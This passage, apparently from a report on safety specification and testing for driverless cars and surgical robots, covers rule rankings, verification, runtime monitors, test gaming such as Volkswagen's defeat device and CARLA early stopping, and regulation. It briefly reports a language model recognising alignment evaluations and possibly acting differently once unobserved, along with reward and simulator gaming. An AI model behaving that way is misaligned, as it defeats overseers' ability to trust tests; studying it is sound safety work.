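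Suppose an obstacle appears in the car's lane, too close for the car to stop. The car can either hit the obstacle or cross a double line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses the line. No number of lower-ranked benefits, such as a shorter trip or a smoother ride, could make the collision the better option.

The choice is harder if there is an oncoming car in the other lane. Censi and colleagues tested this by feeding their planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the other lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and reduced the speed of impact. When the rulebook put avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other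 collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving the wrong way.

The second ranking spares a driver who has done nothing wrong, but results in a harder impact. It also protects the company from liability. A reviewer should find out which of these reasons led the designers to choose it.

The way a rule measures violations can create a loophole. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that has to exceed the limit once gets no further penalty for staying above it. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit instead. But under that rule, four seconds at 90 km/h in a 45 km/h zone counts as better than six seconds at 50 km/h. They also give a version that multiplies the time by the excess speed, which correctly ranks the six seconds at 50 km/h as better.

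A car can also follow its rules until it has no lawful option left. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that overtakes a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. If the car plans only a few seconds ahead, every step looks lawful until it reaches the sign with no room to move back into its lane. The paper proposes a learned policy that reacts as soon as the car's sensors can detect the sign.

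nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and left the order of the other groups open, arguing that engineers should not settle the important priorities without public debate. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, lets users reorder whole groups to suit the situation. For example, an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules about which side of the road to use. Its algorithm can also adjust the order to match people's judgements of example drives, although learning such preferences accurately remains difficult.

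### Surgery: a penalty checked by proof

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, used formal verification to check a surgical system after training. They trained a simulated robot arm to grasp the fat covering a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. They describe their safety terms as constraints, but in training these were penalties of 1 point whenever the robot left a safe workspace or touched certain organs, so in principle enough reward could have outweighed the penalty.

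Formal verification came after training. The trained network gives each possible movement a score and favours the highest. The verification tool takes a whole range of arm positions and calculates the lowest and highest score each movement could receive within it. If a dangerous movement's highest score is below another movement's lowest, the dangerous one can never score highest in that range. If the scores overlap, the tool splits the range into smaller pieces and tries again. Finally, it reports the share of inputs for which the network would break a limit.

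Averaged over 11 limits, the robot trained with the safety penalty would break the limit for 3.07% of inputs, compared with 27.02% without the penalty. It exposed the tumour about equally well either way. But on the side nearest the spine, the robot trained with the penalty would still break the limit for 24.4% of inputs, compared with 91.4% without it.

These are shares of possible inputs, not of operations. Pore and colleagues call the share an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but that holds only if dangerous inputs come up no more often than the rest. The robot rarely encountered them in 1,000 simulated runs, but a patient's anatomy could make them more common. The tool also checked only the network's choices, not whether the simulated tissue behaved like real tissue.

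The study also shows that enforcing some limits can increase harm that nobody measures. When Pore and colleagues trained a robot on only three of the limits, it satisfied those three completely but broke one of the others for 100% of inputs, compared with 29.8% for the robot with no safety penalty.

### Surgery: a penalty against a constraint

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) compares penalties with an explicit constraint. In the simulation, a surgeon and a robot push on the same instrument, which must follow a straight path, go around a rigid obstacle and return to the path.

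Two of the methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, subtract points when the instrument gets too close to the obstacle. The third predicts the highest value a safety signal will reach from the current moment on. The signal is positive when the instrument is less than 0.5 mm from the obstacle, and the robot pursues the task only to the extent that the predicted maximum stays below zero. This limits the signal's highest value rather than its average, but the prediction comes from a learned network and may be wrong.

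The clearest difference appeared when the researchers trained the robot on a sphere and tested it on a cube in a different position.

| Method | Progress along the route | Time close to the planned path | Time in the danger zone | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG (penalty) | 60% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| rMAPPO (penalty) | 96% | 30% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Explicit constraint | 93% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

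The constraint prevented collisions but led to a much wider detour. In a real abdomen, a wide detour could bring the instrument near tissue that the constraint does not cover. MADDPG also had no collisions, but mostly because it stayed in front of the cube for a long time. Reviewers should therefore always check the completion rate alongside the collision rate.

Two people then worked with the trained robots through a force-feedback device, in 60 runs around the sphere. Both robots trained with the constraint completed every run without a collision. Three of the four trained with penalties collided at times, and two failed to finish some runs. But one of the constraint-trained robots pushed against its operator about 94% of the time when both were applying force. The constraint covered the robot's distance from the obstacle but not whether it pushed against the operator. The study shows that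 the method is feasible, but it had only two operators and used no real tissue, so it does not show that the method is safe for patients.

### Monitors and fallbacks

Another approach leaves the learned system unchanged and adds a simpler program that monitors it while it runs. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller drives until a monitor detects that the vehicle is approaching an unsafe state, and then a simple controller with verified behaviour takes over. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the simple controller brakes when the gap falls below the RSS distance, and the main controller resumes once there is a comfortable margin.

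In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor for cases where a car misses an obstacle. It measures shapes with lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure distance. Its method is simple enough that the researchers can prove how tall an obstacle must be for the monitor to detect it at a given distance. From this they calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

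An earlier version of this monitor treated everything in view as being in the car's lane, so an obstacle in the next lane could stall the car. The new version uses the learned system's lane markings. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. In simulation, the researchers made the learned driver miss an obstacle in its lane, and without a monitor it crashed in all ten runs. With either monitor it never crashed, but it never finished the route either, because each run ended when the car stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the old monitor stalled the car and the new one let it continue.

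The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it would not cover someone walking across the road, as happened in the Tempe crash. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

Most monitors check only distances and speeds. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that they can therefore miss errors of meaning in newer driving models that combine images with language, such as misreading a direction or reacting to something that is not there. It proposes a monitor that also checks whether the car's direction is consistent and whether the car is still making progress.

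Adding a monitor can also affect what a system learns. If a car trains with a monitor and is not penalized when the monitor intervenes, the car may learn to drive fast and rely on the monitor to brake. Designers can discourage this by counting every intervention as a failure during training.

The fallback itself has to be safe. Cruise's car dragged a woman because its fallback was to pull over. Braking to a stop is the usual choice, but Waymo's cars blocked intersections by stopping during the San Francisco power cut. Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary stops by first sending the obstacle's position to the main planner so it can look for a safe path. The monitor brakes only if the new path fails its check.

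Surgical robots need different fallbacks at different stages of an operation. A robot that is moving towards an artery can usually stop. If it is already clamping the artery, it has to keep its grip until a surgeon takes over, because letting go could cause bleeding.

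## Testing a system that can satisfy the test without being safe

A company that has built limits and fallbacks into a machine still has to show that they work. Any test sets conditions and a way to score the result, so it is itself a specification. The machine or its builders can satisfy that specification without achieving the safety the test is meant to measure. This applies to both the legal tests that driverless cars must pass for approval and the FDA's competency assessment for autonomous medical devices.

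### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. In the official test, a car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, and then ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

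Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to cheat the laboratory test, so this was fraud by the maker rather than specification gaming by the car. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose it by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a similar road test as well as the laboratory test. A road test is harder for software to detect because traffic, hills and weather vary. But the rules still limit the test to set ranges of temperature, altitude and speed, and a maker can tune a car to do well only within those ranges.

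Current language models often recognise tests, even though nobody programmed them to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If such a model controlled a car or a surgical robot, it might behave differently once testing ended.

### Miles per disengagement

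California's rules for testing self-driving cars required companies to report each disengagement, meaning each time the safety driver took over for safety reasons or the system gave up control because of a failure. Because of these reports, miles driven per disengagement became an especially popular score that looks like a measure of safety.

A company can raise its average miles per disengagement without improving the car. Suppose a car drives 10,000 miles in a city with 10 disengagements, an average of 1,000 miles per disengagement. If the company adds 40,000 easy freeway miles with 2 disengagements, the average rises to about 4,200.

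A disengagement score can also improve when testing becomes more dangerous. Safety drivers who wait longer before taking over will have fewer disengagements and more crashes. A driver who watches television, as Uber's operator did in Tempe, has no disengagements until something goes wrong. The score also counts a takeover at a blocked lane the same as one made a second before the car would have hit a pedestrian.

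Developers can learn more from each takeover by replaying it in simulation to see whether the car would have hit anything, though the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

### A driving benchmark that rewarded stopping

CARLA is a free driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software. Version 2.0 of the leaderboard scored each route by multiplying the percentage completed by an infraction score. The infraction score started at 1, and each offence multiplied it by a penalty factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light.

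Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out why a car could gain by giving up. Let I be the factor by which each kilometre of driving reduces the infraction score on average. After d kilometres of a route of length L, the expected score is roughly

100 × (d / L) × I^d

The score rises in proportion to the distance driven, but infractions shrink it exponentially. It therefore peaks at d = −1 / ln I, where d is the distance in kilometres and I is the fraction of the infraction score kept per kilometre, unless the route ends first. For their own car, I was about 0.43, so the score peaked at about 1.18 km. On a route of 10.3 km, the formula gives about 4.2 points for stopping there and about 0.02 for finishing. Finishing such a route gives the highest score only if I is at least 0.907, which means the car loses less than a tenth of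 its infraction score per kilometre.

Because these were estimates, the team set the car to stop after 1.5 km. The team then compared the same software with and without early stopping on 20 long routes.

| Training data | Stops early? | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town withheld | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
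| Test town withheld | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

CARLA multiplies completion by the infraction score for each route before averaging, so multiplying the two average values does not give the exact average driving score. For the model trained on all towns, stopping early raised the driving score more than fivefold, although the car drove no better.

The winner of the sensor track in CARLA's 2024 challenge used the same trick. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this camera-only system, developed at the self-driving company Wayve. It scored 3.93 when it stopped after 1,300 metres, 4.49 after 1,800, 6.87 after 2,100 and 6.35 after 2,400. The runner-up, from Zimmerlin's team, scored 5.18, so the choice of stopping distance may have decided the winner. Luck also played a part, since three later runs with the 2,100-metre limit scored between 5.3 and 6.8. The car stopped only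 once it was steering almost straight, so that other vehicles would not hit it in the middle of a junction.

The developers did this openly, and the cars had not learned to stop for a higher score. CARLA said that such strategies went against the spirit of the leaderboard and changed the scoring in March 2025. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) gives the new infraction score:

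1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of offences of type j and cⱼ is their weight. If offences are evenly spread along the route, the total score now always rises with distance.

A car can score higher by stopping before the end of its route. A car that has completed 90% of a route without an offence has 90 points. Finishing with one offence of weight 1 would lower its score to 50. This incentive is not entirely bad, because a real car should stop if it is likely to hit someone.

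A benchmark score also means little unless the reader knows how long the routes were. Zimmerlin and colleagues' design scored 84 on a benchmark with routes of about 150 metres and one hazard each. On routes averaging 12 km, with around 100 hazards each, it scored about 1 when it did not stop early.

### Errors in the simulator

Simulators let companies test crashes that are too dangerous to stage on a road, but a learning system can exploit errors in the simulator as well as in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour. In one, players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek exploited bugs in the physics engine, the program that calculates how objects move.

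A similar problem can occur in driving. Earlier researchers trained small racing cars in simulation and found that they swerved rapidly from side to side on real tracks. They thought the cars swerved because switching between extremes can be the mathematically optimal way to drive as fast as possible. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, attribute the swerving instead to the simulator, which let a car turn its wheels from full left to full right instantly and without penalty. A real steering motor takes time to do this, and the swerve upsets the car's balance.

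To stop the swerving, they subtracted 2 points for each full reversal. The swerving disappeared on a one-tenth-scale car, while performance in simulation stayed the same. They argue that if swerving had been the fastest way to drive, penalising it would have slowed the simulated car.

That is good evidence against the earlier explanation, but it also weakens the case for calling the behaviour gaming. If the reversals did not make the simulated car faster, they earned it no extra reward, and the simulator may just have failed to discourage them. Either way, nobody could have found the fault by looking at simulated lap times.

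Checking how accurately a simulator predicts motion may not be enough to show that it will produce working policies. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, retrained 18 copies of a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot. All 18 predicted motion better than the original over both one step and eight steps. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed in a separate physics model, whereas the original had produced policies that could walk. Singh did not use a real robot.

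A secondary test gave more useful results. Singh took a policy already known to walk and ran it in each simulator, and its performance ranked the simulators well. A carmaker could do the same with an older version of its software whose road record it knows. If the simulator does not reproduce that record, its results for the new version deserve little trust.

### Why road mileage is not enough

Testing on real roads avoids simulator errors, but deaths are so rare that test drives reveal little about the death rate. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a company would need to drive to estimate it.

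Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, n must be so large that a car exactly as dangerous as they are would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F)

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the death rate per mile, F, is 0.0000000109. For such a small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The required test distance, ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F), is therefore about 3/F, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

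By the same method, any death during testing raises the required distance, to about 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which a company would observe about 96 deaths. A safer car would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer.

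Robotaxi fleets have grown enough since 2016 to make the distance feasible. A fleet that covers 300,000 miles a day would take two and a half years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo had driven almost that far by June 2026, though there were fatal crashes. But a company drives most of these miles after release, when the public is already exposed to the risk that the driving is supposed to measure.

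The calculation also assumes that F stays the same throughout, but each software update may change it. Waymo's school-bus violations, for example, began with an update. If the company with 300,000 miles a day releases a major update every 90 days, each version covers 27 million miles. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the version causes fewer than about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate.

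Koopman's advice to restart the count of safe miles after each major update may be too strict, because most of the car is unchanged and engineers have other reasons to trust it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the miles as the only evidence. It proposes calculating how much the safe miles add to existing confidence in the car.

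Suppose a reviewer thinks a new version is equally likely to cause 0.5 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. After 27 million miles without a death, the probability of the lower rate rises only from 50% to 60%. If earlier analysis had justified 90% confidence in the lower rate, the same miles would raise it to 93%, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

Injuries and minor crashes are common enough to measure much sooner than deaths. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. A low injury rate is encouraging, but it is only a proxy for a low death rate. A car could avoid many minor crashes and still handle a rare, deadly situation badly.

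### Looking for hazards under ISO 21448

Under ISO 21448, a carmaker should look for dangerous situations instead of waiting to meet them. In the standard, a triggering condition is a situation that exposes a weakness in the system. For a car that must stop for school buses, the work might go as follows.

1. Engineers describe what the car should do and where it will drive, including school routes.
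2. They identify a hazard, such as driving past a stopped bus while a child is crossing, and judge how severe the harm could be.
3. They look for triggering conditions. Low sun may hide the bus's lights, the software may predict that the car is blocking another bus, or a remote worker may give the wrong answer.
4. They change the design or restrict its use, for instance by keeping the car off school routes at certain hours.
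5. They test the car in the conditions they know about.
6. They search for conditions they missed, through varied simulations and supervised driving.
7. They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching after release.

In step 3, a reviewer worried about the objective should ask when the most dangerous action would also score highest. A search that covers only the sensors would miss a case where the car detects the bus perfectly but drives on because of how its priorities are set.

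Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard does not explain how to set a numerical limit on the unknown triggering conditions that remain. In a system this complex, some will always remain, and the hardest to predict are combinations of circumstances that are harmless on their own. They conclude that a car must also be resilient, meaning able to cope with events nobody foresaw.

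The Good–Turing method gives a rough estimate of what a search has missed. Suppose a self-driving car meets 60 types of triggering condition in a million test miles, 20 of them only once. It will then meet new types at a rate of roughly 20 per million miles. If a single type had occurred only once, the rate would be about one per million. The estimate holds only if the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later, and it does not measure how dangerous the new types will be.

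### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires one. Koopman was its main author. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a particular road test or a passing score.

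The argument starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. A company might claim that its car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus's signals are off. That claim depends on at least three others:

- The car detects the signals, which the company supports with tests in rain, darkness and low sun.
- Nothing in the objective outranks staying stopped, which it supports by checking the planner's priorities and testing situations where they conflict.
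- A remote worker cannot release the car by mistake, which it supports by planting errors in a simulated shift.

A reviewer then looks for ways each claim could be false. Thousands of successful stops would support the first claim, but they would not test the second if no other bus had ever waited behind the car.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers vehicle components that use AI. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to problems such as training data that omit important situations, and it requires an argument that the AI component meets its safety requirements. For a pedestrian detector, engineers would first set a limit on how often it may miss someone at a given distance. They would then check that the training data include children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles, test the detector on separate data, and monitor it on the road.

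A detector trained only for high average accuracy can achieve it while missing the few people in wheelchairs. The safety requirement therefore has to specify which errors matter, and engineers have to measure those errors separately.

### Hidden and varied scenarios

An examiner can make a test harder to game by keeping its scenarios secret and varying details such as speeds, distances and weather. This matters because a system can do better in conditions it has trained on. In CARLA, without early stopping, Zimmerlin and colleagues' car completed much less of its routes when its training had not included the test town. The driving score did not reflect this difference.

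Keeping test scenarios secret doesn't fix a flawed scoring rule. CARLA's official test routes were secret, but the scoring formula was public, and Renz and colleagues could compare stopping distances by submitting their driving system several times. Examiners should check the scoring rule for loopholes before the first test, limit the number of attempts and replace scenarios after use. They should also compare results on public and hidden scenarios, because a large gap suggests developers tuned the system to the public ones.

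The mileage formula also applies to test scenarios. If a car passes 300 scenarios drawn at random from a large hidden collection, an examiner can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the collection. How well this result predicts failures on the road depends on how well the collection represents real driving.

### Watching indicators after release

No test before release can find every problem, so UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim is in doubt and the company has to revisit the argument for it.

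Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus no more than once in a million encounters. After 100,000 encounters, it has recorded three violations. If the claim were true, the expected number of violations would be at most 0.1, and the chance of three or more would be at most about 1 in 6,000. The company can therefore reject the claim without waiting for a child to be hurt.

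Near misses, hard braking, and interventions by a safety monitor are useful indicators because they occur much more often than deaths. But an indicator becomes a target once managers are judged by it. A company that wants fewer calls to remote staff can program its cars to ask for help less often, which may be worse than asking too often. Independent counts, such as the schools' own records of Waymo's school-bus violations, help prevent this.

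### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Critics object that a company can write a safety case to obtain approval without learning anything about its product. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

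Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the more general criticism that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Defenders reply that these are reasons to write better safety cases. Haddon-Cave did not propose abolishing them, but wanted them to be short, easy to understand and focused on the main risks. An independent reviewer can be paid to look for false claims, and indicators can expose some that the reviewer misses. Without safety cases, regulators would also rely more on fixed tests, which a maker can defeat, as Volkswagen did.

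This reply is convincing only if somebody has the power to reject the argument. To find out whether anybody does, a reviewer can ask which claims changed during the assessment. If none did, either the first draft was unusually good or nobody seriously tested it. The reviewer can also ask what evidence would make the company withdraw a car, and whether it has ever withdrawn one.

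## Getting and keeping permission for driverless vehicles

A safety case protects the public only if somebody has the power to reject it. Under Britain's new law, a government minister must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself unsupervised. US federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes if one proves dangerous. California, the European Union (EU), China and a new United Nations (UN) regulation all require approval in advance, but they differ in the evidence required and in how quickly permission can be withdrawn.

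Most of these rules cover how the car behaves and how its maker manages safety. They seldom mention the car's objective, so a reviewer who wants to examine it usually has to rely on some other requirement.

### Which human driver

British law and the UN regulation both compare the car with a human driver. The result depends on which human drivers are used, since the average includes drunk and distracted ones. Suppose human drivers average 4 crashes per million miles, with 13 per million in the worst tenth of their mileage and 3 per million in the rest. A car with 3.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones.

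Britain has chosen "careful and competent" drivers as its benchmark for driverless vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this is already the legal benchmark for human driving. A court trying someone for careless driving asks what a competent and careful driver would have done on that occasion, but a regulator has to make the same judgement in advance about millions of trips.

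The law allows the government to set a safety standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, or a higher one. In June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed the equivalent standard. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had thought this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one, and that it would not match international rules. Others feared that a higher standard would delay the cars and their benefits, and one warned that overcautious cars might provoke people to drive aggressively.

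The lower standard is also hard to measure, which weakens the objection about measurement. The department concedes that the responses produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, so it describes the standard through behaviours such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. British officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems, with a benchmark driver good enough to enter training as an examiner.

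Good behaviour on a driving test may be a worse proxy for safety in machines than in people. A person who signals, keeps a safe distance and watches for children usually also knows not to drive off with somebody trapped under the car, but a machine can do well on everything the examiner checks without having learned this.

The department considered a numerical target instead, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided that early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met the target, and that collision records vary in quality between police forces. Britain has roughly 5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a company's cars would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no worse than this.

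### United Kingdom

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the transport secretary the power to authorise driverless vehicles. A vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. It must do this without needing anyone to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately. The authorisation must name the places and circumstances in which the vehicle passes, so a car could have permission for city streets but not motorways.

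The transport secretary cannot authorise anything under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published ten draft principles for consultation. Under one, vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which is close to what Bonnefon and colleagues recommended to the European Commission. Under another, vehicles should be compared with human drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in places like those where the vehicles will operate. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the consultation ran until 9 September and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. The law firm Jones Day, in *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026), expects the whole Act to come into force from late 2027.

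Until then, companies can apply to run driverless pilots. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out what they need:

- a special order exempting the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended
- a listing as a vehicle that can safely drive itself
- a passenger-service permit, if the vehicle will carry passengers

The applicant must submit a safety case and show that it has a safety management system (an organised way of finding and controlling risks). Officials also check whether the applicant's simulations are suitable for the tests it ran in them. Remote staff may only advise the car, and the applicant must show how it would handle a slow or failed connection.

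The pilot rules come closer than most to covering a bad objective. They require a car to be free from unreasonable risk from malfunctions and from "insufficiencies in the intended functionality". An objective that ranks clearing the road above waiting for a school bus is such an insufficiency, and the safety case should address it. But the rules do not require applicants to submit the planner's weights or priorities, so an assessor may never see them without asking.

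As of September 2026, no one had used the legal route to permission for driverless passenger services. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars Uber runs with the British company Wayve have minicab licences, so the law requires a human driver. Transport for London can consent to a driverless service or refuse it, but cannot manage one once it is running. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that London's mayor wants stronger powers and a cap on the number of robotaxis. The local manager of Freenow, a taxi app that hopes to launch driverless cars in London as early as 2027, said in the same article that the national framework was an important reason for investing in Britain.

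Once the Act is in force, the transport secretary will be able to suspend, vary or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle commits a single traffic infraction. A suspected infraction will be enough for a temporary suspension while officials investigate. The company cannot defend itself by arguing about what the software "intended", because an infraction is anything that would be an offence if a person were in control and nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind.

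Investigators will also be able to demand documents and interviews to find out "whether, how or why" a vehicle committed an infraction. This is the Act's clearest power to examine the objective a driving system follows. If a car passed a stopped school bus, for example, officials could require the company to show how its planner had scored the options of waiting and driving on.

Pilot operators must send an initial report of the most urgent incidents within 24 hours and reports of others within 30 days. Reportable incidents will include traffic infractions as well as collisions. Under the Act, giving officials false safety information, or failing to give information they require, can lead to up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a raised risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously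 injures someone. The person a company names as responsible for the information can also be guilty, unless that person took all reasonable precautions. In the United States, by comparison, Cruise paid about $2.1 million in total for incomplete reporting.

### The United Nations and the European Union

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls it the first international regulation of its kind. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as UN Regulation No. 185. British officials expected it to come into force in early 2027. It covers cars, buses and lorries, and requires their driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

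Countries that apply the regulation will approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, and will generally accept one another's approvals. The maker must provide a safety management system and a safety case. The approval authority also looks at the maker's test methods, whether in simulation, on a track or on the road. After approval, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report on their safety.

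The forum adopted a parallel text for countries outside that system of shared approvals, including the United States and China. It contains much the same duties, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries can choose whether to write it into their own law, and can go further. GlobalAutoRegs records a delegate describing a national regulation that was based on the draft but had additional and more detailed provisions.

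A safety case must include an argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, so a thorough one would cover the objective that the driving system is designed to pursue. But one country's authority may accept a weak argument that another's would reject, and that approval could then allow the same car onto roads elsewhere. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

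An EU regulation adopted in 2022 lets a national authority approve a fully automated vehicle after auditing the maker's safety management and testing the vehicle. The original text limited each maker to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. Approval lets the maker sell the vehicle, but each member country decides where it may drive.

The EU text also gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indication of acceptable risk, whereas Britain declined to suggest a number. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, well under half the US rate for human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet this level, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. That would take a fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, more than five years, so at first an authority could only judge whether the company's calculations were plausible.

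Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving directly regulates one part of the objective. If a car cannot avoid endangering someone's life, its software may not weigh people by personal characteristics. This puts part of the German Ethics Commission's rule 9 into law. An assessor can check compliance by looking at the inputs to the planner's cost function, which is much easier than judging whether the whole function is sensible.

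### United States

The manufacturer certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards sets a minimum for how well software must drive, and no federal official approves a car's driving before it goes on sale.

A vehicle that doesn't meet an equipment standard, such as one without mirrors, needs an exemption from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The usual exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year. A driverless car with ordinary controls needs no exemption, so a vehicle may face more federal scrutiny for lacking mirrors than for being trained with a reward function that penalizes crashes too little.

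The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in early 2026, would have required manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would have raised the cap on exemptions to 90,000 vehicles. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that US transport unions oppose an autonomous-vehicle bill because of safety concerns.

NHTSA's main power applies after a vehicle is released. Federal law defines a defect to include any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material", and defines vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk, so a vehicle can be defective even if no part breaks. Tesla's rolling stops led to a recall although the software did what its engineers intended. This definition suits faulty objectives well because NHTSA only has to show that the car's performance creates an unreasonable risk. It does not have to prove whether the car gamed its reward, followed a bad rule or met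 a case nobody had specified.

A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. If it refuses, the agency can order a recall and defend the order in court. NHTSA can also open a recall query to check whether a repair was adequate, as it did for Waymo's school-bus update. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) reported an industry dispute over whether recall rules apply to prototypes that a company operates itself for testing.

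To find defects, NHTSA relies partly on a crash-reporting order that it first issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. The second amendment, in 2023, added a five-day deadline for reporting some crashes. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company has to report a crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had a serious result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a notice published in May 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to collect these reports for another three years, with some changes.

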